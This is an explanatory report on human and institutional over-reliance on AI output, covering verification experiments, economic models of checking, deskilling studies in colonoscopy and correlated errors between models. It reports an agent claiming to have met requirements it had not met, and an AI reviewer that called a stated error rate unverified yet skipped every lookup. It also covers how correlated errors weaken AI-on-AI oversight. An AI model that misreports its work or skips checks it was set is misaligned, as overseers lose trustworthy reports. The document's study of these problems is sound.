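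For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display with links to the evidence for each item. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the old one for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could look anything up. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was higher with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

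The new display may have reassured people because it put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, including some it hadn't. But participants who correctly rejected an answer did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. With only twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain. The increase in confidence could be anything from negligible to very large, and a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

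Participants in the third study were trying to find mistakes, yet a few minutes of checking still missed nearly half of the wrong answers when the output was a long chain of steps. People may well miss more in everyday use. Half of the answers in the study were wrong, which gave participants plenty of reason to be suspicious, and several said they wouldn't make the same effort in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake. Making less effort on unimportant tasks may be sensible. It is more worrying that a display could raise users' confidence without helping them catch more errors, because someone who overestimates the agent's reliability will check it less next time.

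### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

The best-known experiment on relying on AI at work took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic tasks and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. About half of the consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly without human guidance. These consultants had to make a recommendation based on figures and interviews with customers and company staff.

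| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

In the two AI groups combined, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes the drop correctly, but the paper's abstract calls it "19% less likely", which slightly understates it. The AI groups also finished sooner and got higher ratings for coherence, so a manager judging by speed and presentation would have preferred the answers that were more often wrong.

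Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on the AI too much. By the outcome definition they clearly did, since access to AI led many of them to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. It is less clear whether closer checking would have been worth the effort. Lijo calculates that using AI on this task was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer later would cost less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. A bad recommendation to a real client would usually cost far more than that, but no client was going to act on the consultants' recommendations.

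The consultants had some reason to try. All but the bottom 5% of those who made an honest effort got a credit towards their annual bonus, and the firm told supervisors who the top 20% were. Even so, a consultant could have correctly judged that half an hour of extra checking wasn't worth it, or mistakenly believed that GPT-4 was good at this kind of problem. Lijo points out that the published results fit both explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by changing the stakes, or by telling some participants how often the AI gets the task wrong.

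The group given the introduction may have done worse because it made them too confident in GPT-4. They had the same incentives as the other AI users, so low stakes alone don't explain their worse results. Or the introduction may have made it easier to hand over the whole task. With about 120 people in each group, the 11-point gap could also be partly chance.

The experiment shows that experienced professionals, working on familiar kinds of problems, can fail to recognise a task on which an AI will mislead them. The 19 points don't measure how much AI harms consultants' work in general, because the researchers picked the task to find a weakness. Current systems are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and might do well on this task.

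### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo ran an experiment that could separate the effect of a reviewer's beliefs from the effect of the stakes, but the reviewer was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person. The model received short briefs, each containing nine financial figures about three companies, and could look up each figure in the companies' filings. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each wrong figure that reached the client as ten hours lost, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained a mistake.

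Lijo put one wrong figure into 30% of the briefs in a set of 40. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it caught every mistake. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up an average of 7.2 fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

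The AI reviewer missed mistakes only in figures it hadn't looked up in the filings. Whenever it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. The people in the Microsoft studies, by contrast, examined the agent's work and still missed its errors. But the AI reviewer had an easier job, since each lookup gave it a plain number to compare.

A warning to the reviewer did little good. In a third version, Lijo again gave the false rate of 3% but added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer let wrong figures through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then looked nothing up.

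The experiment demonstrates over-reliance more cleanly than the studies of people do, because it fixed the cost of checking, the cost of a mistake and the true error rate. The reviewer checked too little because it was wrong about the error rate; skipping the checks was the right decision given what it believed. But as Lijo says, the experiment is not direct evidence about people. It tested one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions. It is more directly relevant to companies that use AI to check AI, as the software company in He and colleagues' study did for most of its code.

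### Using AI too little

Experiments that give people a faulty AI system can easily find over-reliance but can hardly find under-reliance. Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 covers both and finds that people neither distrust nor defer to algorithms in general. They may turn down useful AI because they can't see how it works, distrust the institution behind it, want to keep control of a decision, or have seen an algorithm make a mistake. In other settings, they prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

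Irlenbusch argues that researchers can't tell from use alone whether people are relying on AI to the right degree. They also need evidence of how reliable the system was. Judging skipped checks requires the same evidence, since the 66% in the Melbourne survey may include many people who were right not to check, and some of those who checked everything may have been wasting their time. Refusing to use an accurate system isn't always a mistake either, since some people object on principle to letting a machine make certain decisions about them.

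The other half of the consultants' experiment shows how under-reliance can do harm. There, 385 consultants worked on ideas for a new shoe, a project on which GPT-4 did well. Those with AI finished their tasks about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers at 5.7 to 5.9 out of ten on average, compared with 4.4 for those without. A consultant who refused to use AI on this project would have done slower and worse work, and one who rewrote good drafts out of suspicion would have lost some of the same benefit. Accepting GPT-4's answers with little scrutiny could therefore help on one assignment and lead to a wrong recommendation on another, and the consultants could not easily tell from the tasks which kind they had.

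Lijo's experiment also included a case of too much checking. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 20 briefs, and the reviewer had no information about how often it made mistakes. The reviewer looked up every figure in every brief and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs by itself, and took 3.2 times as long. Across the whole experiment, the smaller model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check only became worthwhile at an error rate of 4.5%, so the reviewer could have skipped all 20 checks if it had had those results.

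## Why unchecked use spreads within and between firms

Before the credit-report firm bought its AI system, an analyst needed about ninety minutes to write a report. A half-hour check by a colleague would have been a quarter of the total work. Now the system drafts the report almost instantly, and the half-hour check is nearly all the work. A competitor that skips the check can produce reports with hardly any labour and charge less. The banks can compare prices but can't see which firms check their reports, so the careful firm may have to drop its checks or lose some of its clients.

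In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI reduces the cost of producing work much faster than people can reduce the cost of verifying it, so firms will increasingly profit from using output that nobody has verified. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can work with broad autonomy on many kinds of task.) Murray's summary of their work for MIT's business school, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, adds that competition can push companies to put systems into use before people have fully checked them. The argument rests on a theoretical model of the whole economy, which Catalini, Hui and Wu don't estimate from firms' records.

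### Two costs that fall at different speeds

In the model, the cost of automating a task is

difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

Doubling computing power halves this cost for every task. A firm automates a task when the cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it.

Verifying means finding out whether the work did what it was meant to do. Its cost is

wage × time until the result is known / experience of the verifier

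A programmer whose code doesn't compile finds out in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. Experienced people can often tell sooner, but they also cost more. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring a more experienced person makes verification more expensive. For example, if someone with twice the experience takes half the time but earns 2.8 times as much, each verification costs about 40% more. Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced verifiers to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work in which people learn.

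A firm verifies a task only if doing so costs no more than it is willing to spend. Combining the two costs gives four kinds of task, shown here with examples from the credit-report firm.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": copying figures from filings | "Runaway risk zone": predicting which companies will fail within two years |
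| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone": visiting a warehouse to see whether the stock exists | "Pure tacit zone": deciding whether to open an office abroad |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. This does little harm when a drone films the warehouse, because an analyst can watch the film. It is riskier when an AI system writes the plan for the foreign office. The plan may be persuasive and take only minutes to produce, but the firm will learn only years later whether it was any good.

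The verification formula overstates how much work it takes to check an output when there is already a record to compare it with. A wrong debt figure may cause no damage for eighteen months, but an analyst can catch it today by checking the filings. Catalini and colleagues allow for such cases, giving mathematical proofs and protein structure prediction as examples where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

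The four zones also leave out how often the AI is wrong. If a system were almost never wrong about which companies would fail, using its predictions unchecked could be sensible even though verifying them was impractical. Unchecked use in the "runaway risk zone" is therefore not always over-reliance.

### Harm that falls on someone else

Copying figures is in the safe zone, but the firm's analysts stopped checking the figures the system copied. Even a check that takes little effort may not be worth it to the firm, because the bank bears most of the loss from a wrong figure. A mistake can also hurt people who have no dealings with the firm. If the system overstates a small company's debt, a bank may turn down the company's loan application, and neither the bank nor the company will necessarily discover the error.

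An externality is a cost that a business imposes on others without paying for it. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm chooses its verification budget to minimize the sum of that budget and the part of the harm it will have to pay for. If it pays for none of the harm, it spends as little on verifying as it can. The total harm depends on how much work AI does, what share of that work nobody verifies and how far the AI departs from what people wanted. If a firm doubles its use of AI while the other two factors stay the same, the harm doubles.

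There is some evidence that production is outgrowing review. Code changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Catalini and colleagues cite surveys by DORA, a research group at Google, in which greater AI use was associated with less stable software releases. But neither finding shows that skipped checks harmed outsiders, and software companies may differ from other firms.

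The prediction that the gap will keep widening also assumes that AI can't do most of the verifying. *Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with help from AI models, objects that a system with the judgement Catalini and colleagues expect of future AI wouldn't need a person to verify its work. They would reply that an AI checker built like the AI that did the work is likely to miss the same mistakes. That danger is real, but they assume it is large without measuring it. If a differently built checker could compare figures with filings cheaply and reliably, the cost of checking credit reports would fall along with the cost of writing them.

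### When colleagues stop checking

An analyst who has time to check AI answers may still stop if everyone around her has stopped. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this with 400 artificial users over 100 rounds. In each round, a user gets a task and either does it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks the answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a partly right answer half a point and a wrong answer nothing, with points deducted for effort.

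The agents learn how good the AI is as they go. Those who check an answer find out whether it was right, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is. An agent who never checks can therefore keep overrating the AI for a long time.

Biswas then adds social influence. Accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive the more of an agent's neighbours did so in the previous round. The bonus is

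strength of social influence × share of neighbours who accepted unchecked

In the main experiment, the tasks are hard and the AI is poor. Without social influence, agents check in 29% of their choices. As the strength of social influence rises to 0.6, checking falls to 0.2%. The average loss per task from answers accepted unchecked rises from 0.30 to 0.52, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a partly right one as half. AI quality and task difficulty do not change, so the increase comes entirely from the agents' influence on each other.

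But an influence of 0.6 is strong, because an agent whose neighbours all accept answers unchecked gains 0.6 points for doing the same, more than half the value of a right answer. On these tasks, skipping a check saves an average of about 0.15 points of effort, a quarter of what the agent gains by going along with the others. Biswas chose these values to study how the mechanism works and did not fit them to data from real workplaces. The simulation therefore shows that imitation could almost eliminate checking, but it doesn't measure how much this has happened in any actual firm.

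When agents instead learned from their neighbours' results and gained nothing by imitating them, their opinions of the AI became more alike, and the average loss stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. Results were almost the same whether the agents had random connections or a few of them had very many. Well-connected agents mattered more when they passed on opinions instead of results. If they began with a low opinion of the AI, the loss fell from 0.299 to 0.272. So an influential analyst who distrusts the system might make her colleagues a little more careful.

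The agents can see whether their neighbours checked, but office workers often can't. At the credit-report firm, an analyst sees only that a colleague has sent out nine reports by Friday afternoon. She may guess that he didn't check them, or she may think he is just faster and try to keep up. A manager who praises his speed without knowing how he achieved it adds to the pressure. Workers could therefore imitate each other based on output figures even if nobody talks about checking, though the effect would probably be weaker than when everyone can see who checks.

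### A steep decline without a tipping point

Biswas also works out a simplified version by hand, in which everyone is alike and chooses between accepting answers unchecked and being careful. The share who accept unchecked, u, settles where

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (s × u − c)))

Here, s is the strength of social influence, and c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts answers unchecked. θ measures how consistently people choose the better option for them. At θ = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the better option.

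Sudden tipping is possible only if θ × s is greater than 4 and c lies within a certain range. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, the product is 6 and the range runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. At c = 0.30, the same group can settle with either 7% or 93% accepting answers unchecked, depending on where it started. Suppose it starts at 7% and c slowly falls as being careful becomes less worthwhile. When c drops just below 0.26, the share accepting answers unchecked jumps from about 21% to 96%. Raising c back to 0.30 would not undo the jump, because c has to exceed 0.34 before most people become careful again.

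The full simulation had no such jump. Biswas started some runs with trusting agents and others with distrustful ones, and both ended up at the same rate of checking at every strength of influence. This was true even when θ was 30, which makes the product 18, far above 4. Biswas explains that differences among the agents, chance events in a limited population and changing beliefs about the AI smooth out the transition. In the full model, checking declines steeply but continuously, although Biswas writes in the abstract that social influence "tips the population into collective overreliance".

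A gradual decline in checking is harder for managers to notice than a sudden one, but easier to reverse. In the full simulation, weakening the influence would bring checking back to its earlier level, whereas in the simplified version the firm might have to do much more to recover than it would have needed to do to prevent the decline.

### Making checks visible or cheaper

Biswas tested three remedies on hard tasks with a poor AI, starting from a social influence of 0.3. The last column of the table shows the average number of points agents lost compared with their best possible choice.

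| Condition | Choices with a check | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking made visible, at a strong setting | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social influence reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking reduced by 75% | 12% | 0.24 |

When checking is made visible, agents also gain by checking when their neighbours check, so imitation promotes checking. The credit-report firm might mark each report with the name of the analyst who compared its figures, so that colleagues could see how many reports had been checked.

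Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do is more effective than making checks easier, but the two remedies weren't equally strong. An agent whose neighbours all checked gained 1 point for checking, over three times the most she could gain by copying unchecked use. Making checking easier saved her only about 0.11 points per task, and removing the burden entirely would have saved only 0.15. When the reward for checking was smaller, visibility restored only part of the checking. The comparison shows that easier checks can't do much against strong social pressure. Where pressure is weak, easier checking may still be the better remedy, as it was in Lijo's model of a single analyst.

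The table makes the cheaper check look worse than it was. It tripled the share of choices with a check, yet the average loss rose slightly. This is probably because the loss is measured against the best available choice. Checking becomes a better choice when it is cheaper, so agents who still don't check forgo more. Biswas proposes testing the predictions with experiments that vary whether workers see colleagues check AI output or accept it unchecked.

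### Leaving the checks to others

Firms may also skip checks because they benefit from other firms' care. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by skipping needed checks on AI output, whatever other firms do, but all firms would be better off if none skipped them.

Suppose two firms sell AI-drafted credit reports and checking costs each of them £3,000 a month. Each firm that checks makes banks more willing to buy such reports from anyone, which earns both firms an extra £2,000 a month. Their monthly gains are as follows.

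| | Other firm checks | Other firm doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | £1,000 | −£1,000 |
| Firm doesn't check | £2,000 | £0 |

Each firm is £1,000 better off not checking, whatever the other does. So neither checks and neither earns anything extra, although each would have earned an extra £1,000 if both had checked.

Firms are more tempted to skip checking in a larger market. If ten firms share equally the £4,000 monthly benefit from each firm's checking, a firm that spends £3,000 on checking gets only £400 in return. Yet each would still gain £1,000 a month if all ten checked. Hila draws here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people in large groups have more reason to free-ride, or enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it.

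Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about what firms learn by verifying. If the credit-report firm discovers that its system takes debt figures from the wrong column in shipping companies' accounts, every competitor with the same system could use that information. The firm pays for the discovery but gains little when competitors use it, so it invests less in looking for such faults than would be best for everyone. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of their theory and leave the full mathematics for a later version.

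Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and doesn't measure it. If a firm's own checks brought it more than £3,000 a month, it would check regardless of what its competitors did. This could happen if its clients compared reports and left after finding mistakes. Whether a real market is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much of the benefit from checking each firm keeps.

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape the dilemma. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move did well. But that strategy requires players to know what the others did. A firm can't tell from a competitor's report whether anyone checked it, so it can't reward care or punish neglect.

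Agreement is easier within a small team. Hila describes a second game, in which people do best when they all disclose how they used AI and record where their results came from. If everyone else keeps records, each person does better by keeping them too. But someone who keeps records alone does worse than someone who joins the others in keeping none, so the habit is hard to start. A conversation may be enough for a team to settle on the better habit, and Hila argues that explicit discussion also creates obligations that watching colleagues doesn't. Large groups are more likely to need rules and penalties.

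Without rules, Hila expects that careful users could end up in a "delegation lock-in", where they stop checking because everyone else works faster without it. Hila writes the benefit of delegating to AI as

quality of results / effort + r × number of users

Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people get worse at judging the results. But each additional user adds r, the convenience of working the same way as others. As long as r is larger than the loss of quality per unit of effort, delegating becomes more attractive to each person even as the results get worse. Hila considers other outcomes plausible, including a lasting minority who continue to check. The paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate which outcome is most likely.

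### When liability makes firms check

Penalties can change the result of the game. In the two-firm example, an expected penalty of more than £1,000 a month for not checking makes checking the better choice. With ten firms, the penalty has to exceed £2,600 a month. Many professionals already face penalties of this kind. *Theory Slop* points out that lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on their work under a licence, and argues that using AI output unchecked would end their careers.

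The objection is strong for such professions, and Catalini and colleagues accept part of it. They expect firms to pay for expert verification where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, financial services and defence. Liability works especially well for court papers because the other side's lawyers can look up a citation within days, a mistake is obvious once they do, and the document names the person responsible.

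Some lawyers have filed citations invented by AI despite these risks. A penalty motivates someone to check only if she thinks a mistake is likely enough. In Lijo's example, an analyst who would bear the whole ten-hour loss from a wrong figure should check when more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If she believes that 0.1% are faulty, she won't check, even if the real rate is 10%. A signature can also stop showing that work was checked if the signer no longer reads it, as with the label on the course materials whose verifier had begun to skim.

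Liability is much weaker when victims can't trace their losses. Suppose a wrong figure does ten hours' worth of damage, as in Lijo's example, and the credit-report firm must pay for all of it, but only when a client traces the figure back to the firm. The checking threshold then depends on how many wrong figures clients trace.

| Wrong figures traced to the firm | Expected cost to the firm per wrong figure | Error rate above which checking pays |
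|---|---|---|
| All | 600 minutes | 0.85% |
| Half | 300 minutes | 1.7% |
| One in ten | 60 minutes | 10% |
| One in twenty | 30 minutes | 25% |
| One in forty | 15 minutes | 100% |

If clients trace only one wrong figure in forty, the firm never gains by checking, even if every draft contains a fault. This could happen even if the law had no gaps. The bank may never connect a bad loan with the report, and a company that was wrongly turned down for a loan may never learn that the report existed. If a wrong figure raises the interest on a small loan by £40, suing over it would cost more than the borrower could recover, even if thousands of others had the same problem.

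In principle, larger damages could make up for the errors that nobody traces. If clients trace one wrong figure in ten, making the firm pay ten times the loss restores the threshold of 0.85%. But a firm of thirty people may go bankrupt before it can pay, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how large the damages are.

Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend that firms using highly autonomous AI carry liability insurance or set money aside to cover the harm. They also expect companies to compete by promising to pay for their AI's mistakes, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Murray quotes Catalini predicting that companies able to understand and insure these risks will be the ones that profit. A bank might well pay more for a credit report that came with such a promise, which would give the firm selling the report a reason to check it. But the spread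 of these promises is a forecast, and Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest harms.

To set a price, insurers would also need standard incident reports and records of what the AI systems did. The credit-report firm could offer little of this, because its analysts stopped recording mistakes when they stopped looking for them.

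## How weakness builds up unseen while nothing goes wrong

Once the analysts at the credit-report firm stop comparing figures with the filings, they can learn very little from a month without a recorded mistake. The drafts may all have been right, or the banks may not have noticed the wrong ones yet. The month still feels like a good one, even though the firm may be losing the skills and spare hours it would need to start checking again.

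### Confidence that grows with every quiet month

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long calm periods make financial crises more likely, because lenders and borrowers who have seen nothing go wrong take on more debt. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary paper, applies this idea to AI. Each person in the model has a stock of unaided skill, which is the ability to reason and verify without AI. Each also has a stock of "cognitive debt", work done with AI that the person couldn't reproduce, verify or correct alone. The two stocks change as follows:

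skill next period = (1 − δ) × skill now + learning from unaided work + learning from practice

debt next period = (1 + r) × debt now + new debt from using AI − debt repaid by practice

In Meng's simulation, each period skill fades by 4% and debt grows by 10%, even if nobody adds to it. People who hand more of their work to AI learn less from that work and take on more debt. The debt does no harm while the AI works normally. When the AI fails or cannot do a task, output falls in proportion to the debt.

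How much people hand over depends partly on how likely they think such a failure is. They revise that belief with a simple rule:

perceived risk next period = (1 − λ) × perceived risk now + λ (only if there was a crisis)

If the learning rate λ is 0.1, each quiet period cuts the perceived risk by a tenth, so a perceived risk of 5% falls to 1.7% after ten periods and to 0.6% after twenty. The calculation doesn't include the true risk, so people become equally confident whether the system has become safer or more dangerous.

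In Meng's model, the true risk of a crisis rises while nothing goes wrong. That risk depends on the ratio of debt to skill across the economy and on how few companies supply the AI. As people grow more confident, they use more AI, which raises the ratio and therefore the risk. Once the ratio is high enough, expected losses rise faster than the ratio does, because crises become both more likely and more harmful. If doubling the ratio doubled both the chance of a crisis and the damage, expected losses would quadruple.

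Meng's introduction attributes the falling estimate of risk to rational Bayesian updating, which means revising a belief by as much as the evidence warrants, but Meng later explains that the rule is adaptive, not fully Bayesian. Someone who thought the risk was constant and had seen one failure in twenty periods would, after ten more periods without a failure, lower her estimate from 5% to 3.3% (one in thirty), not to 1.7%. Someone who knew that growing reliance raises the risk might not lower her estimate at all. The people in the model judge the risk by how often crises have happened and overlook the effect of their own behaviour. This mistake is plausible, but Meng assumes it without testing it.

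The model also assumes that AI gets worse as people use it more, because AI-written text contaminates the data for training new systems and fewer people can correct the errors. Recent experience contradicts this, since AI systems have become much more capable even as their use has spread quickly. Dropping the assumption would help one part of Meng's argument, because declining quality discourages people in the model from using more AI. But it would also expose a bigger problem, which is that the true risk of a crisis in the model doesn't depend on how good the AI is. If a new system cuts the firm's error rate from 10% to 0.5%, the real danger may fall along with the perceived one, and analysts may be right to check less.

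The rising ratio also follows partly from the model's assumptions. Meng's proof leaves out practice, although people in the model choose to do some, and it relies on debt that grows by itself. Bank debt grows because the bank charges interest, but it is less obvious why the debt from a folder of unread credit reports should grow at 10%, unless analysts copy old figures into new reports.

In the model, a long calm becomes unlikely as the true risk rises. If the risk of a crisis is 20% in each period, the chance of ten quiet periods in a row is only 11%. But everyone in the model notices a crisis when it happens. The credit-report firm could send out a wrong debt figure every week and never hear about it, so its calm could last much longer. Lenders can be in the same position when their information about the collateral behind their loans goes out of date because nobody inspects it.

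A good record may also come from tasks unlike those the AI is later trusted with. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect financial firms to trust AI with simple, repetitive work first, then with more important decisions because it did the simple work well. They compare this to the Peter principle, by which organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. The most important financial decisions come during crises, and each crisis differs from the earlier ones in the AI's training data. They therefore expect AI to be least reliable when a mistake would do the most damage, though they argue this without measurements. The credit-report firm would make this mistake if, after two years of correct turnover figures, it let the system predict which companies will go bankrupt.

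### Doctors who worked without the AI again

The most direct evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

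The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, and there were too few cancers to compare (six before and eight after). Zhou's main worry is that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the study didn't record. It did record more men in the later group, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found slightly more in that group. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

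Three months is a short time to lose a skill practiced for years, so the doctors may instead have paid less attention. According to Scientific American, Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the study, think that constant exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that the doctors shifted their effort from spotting growths to examining the bowel wall more completely and deciding what to do about what they found. On this view, the shift is harmful only if a hospital fails to keep up the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

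*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
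| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but didn't clearly keep the gain. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from it. This is weak evidence against another of Meng's predictions, that the most skilled people will lose skill fastest because they benefit more from AI and use it more. Meng concedes that the prediction fails if AI helps less skilled people more.

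The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI system more than one that keeps it but has to manage without it for an afternoon. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a substantial loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

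*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence on colonoscopy inconsistent. So it is uncertain whether routine AI use makes experienced doctors less skilled, and even less certain whether it affects analysts or programmers this way.

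If lack of practice makes people worse at checking, even a modest loss of skill could matter. In Lijo's model of checking, an analyst needs five minutes on average to find a fault in a draft that has one. Suppose that lack of practice doubles this to ten. At an error rate of 10%, she should now check each draft for nearly 18 minutes instead of 12, and faults will still get through in 1.7% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The error rate below which she should not check at all also doubles. At an error rate of 1.5%, she should therefore go from about three minutes of checking per draft to none, which would give her even less practice.

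van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off and record how doctors perform with and without it. The separate records matter because an overall detection rate can stay high while unaided performance falls.

### Fewer people learning to check

Even if no one forgets anything, a firm can also lose skill when AI takes over the junior work that trained its experts, as Catalini and colleagues expect. At the credit-report firm, new analysts used to spend their days copying figures out of filings. This dull work taught them what a haulage company's debts normally look like, so they could tell when a figure needed a second look.

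Suppose an analyst needs five years of junior work to learn to spot a wrong figure quickly. If a firm stops hiring juniors today, the saving in wages appears in the first month's accounts. Its current juniors will keep becoming experienced analysts for another five years, and only then will retirements start to leave gaps. Filling a gap will take five more years.

The research on trainee doctors is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied only six doctors, but reports that those trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those trained conventionally. In Norway, the less experienced doctors showed no sign of harm. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up after AI arrived. In both longer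 studies, however, the doctors were gaining experience anyway, which could have hidden some loss.

AI may also harm learning less in colonoscopy than in office work, because the trainee still steers the camera, looks at the spot the AI marks and decides what it is. An analyst who forwards a finished AI report has done none of the work. However, a firm could train juniors by giving them old drafts with known mistakes to find, and it will need fewer experts if AI drafts improve. The argument about junior work is strongest for firms that stop training before they know whether the drafts will improve.

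### Mistakes that different models share

A company with too few human checkers can have one AI system check another's work. The software company that He and colleagues studied did this for 84% of its code changes. This works only to the extent that the second system detects the first one's errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built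 them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own.

Suppose the credit-report firm's system gets a figure wrong in 10% of drafts. The firm buys a second, equally accurate system to copy the figures separately, and an analyst checks only where the two disagree. If the systems' mistakes were independent, the second would also make a mistake on 10% of the faulty drafts. Even if it gave the same wrong figure in a third of those, only about 0.3% of reports would go out with a fault. That is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, so the analyst wouldn't need to check any further.

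But both systems may make mistakes on the same difficult accounts. If the second system is wrong on half of the drafts that the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong figure in 60% of those, then 3% of reports go out with an error. That is about nine times as many as the firm expects and well above the threshold. Worse, the analyst will be especially confident in these reports because the two systems agree on them.

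The 60% figure comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and it may overstate the problem. Two models can choose the same wrong answer because the question has one tempting option, or because the answer key is wrong. Answering a test question from memory is also different from looking up a figure in a filing. Lijo's AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, but Lijo had planted those mistakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewer would catch the kind it tends to make itself. A firm can test this by having people check a random sample of the reports on which its two systems agree.

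### Many firms with the same fault

Mistakes can cluster across firms as well as within one. Suppose a hundred credit-report firms each have a 1% chance every month that their AI system goes badly wrong. If every firm uses a different system, on average one firm fails each month. At least one fails in 63% of months, and the others can learn from it. If they all use the same system, all hundred fail together in one month out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other 99.

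The average number of failures is the same in both cases. But the chance of ten months without a failure is 90% with a shared system and almost zero with separate systems. If people judge risk as they do in Meng's model, firms that share a system will usually grow more confident during that time. A common-mode failure therefore does more damage at once and comes with fewer warnings.

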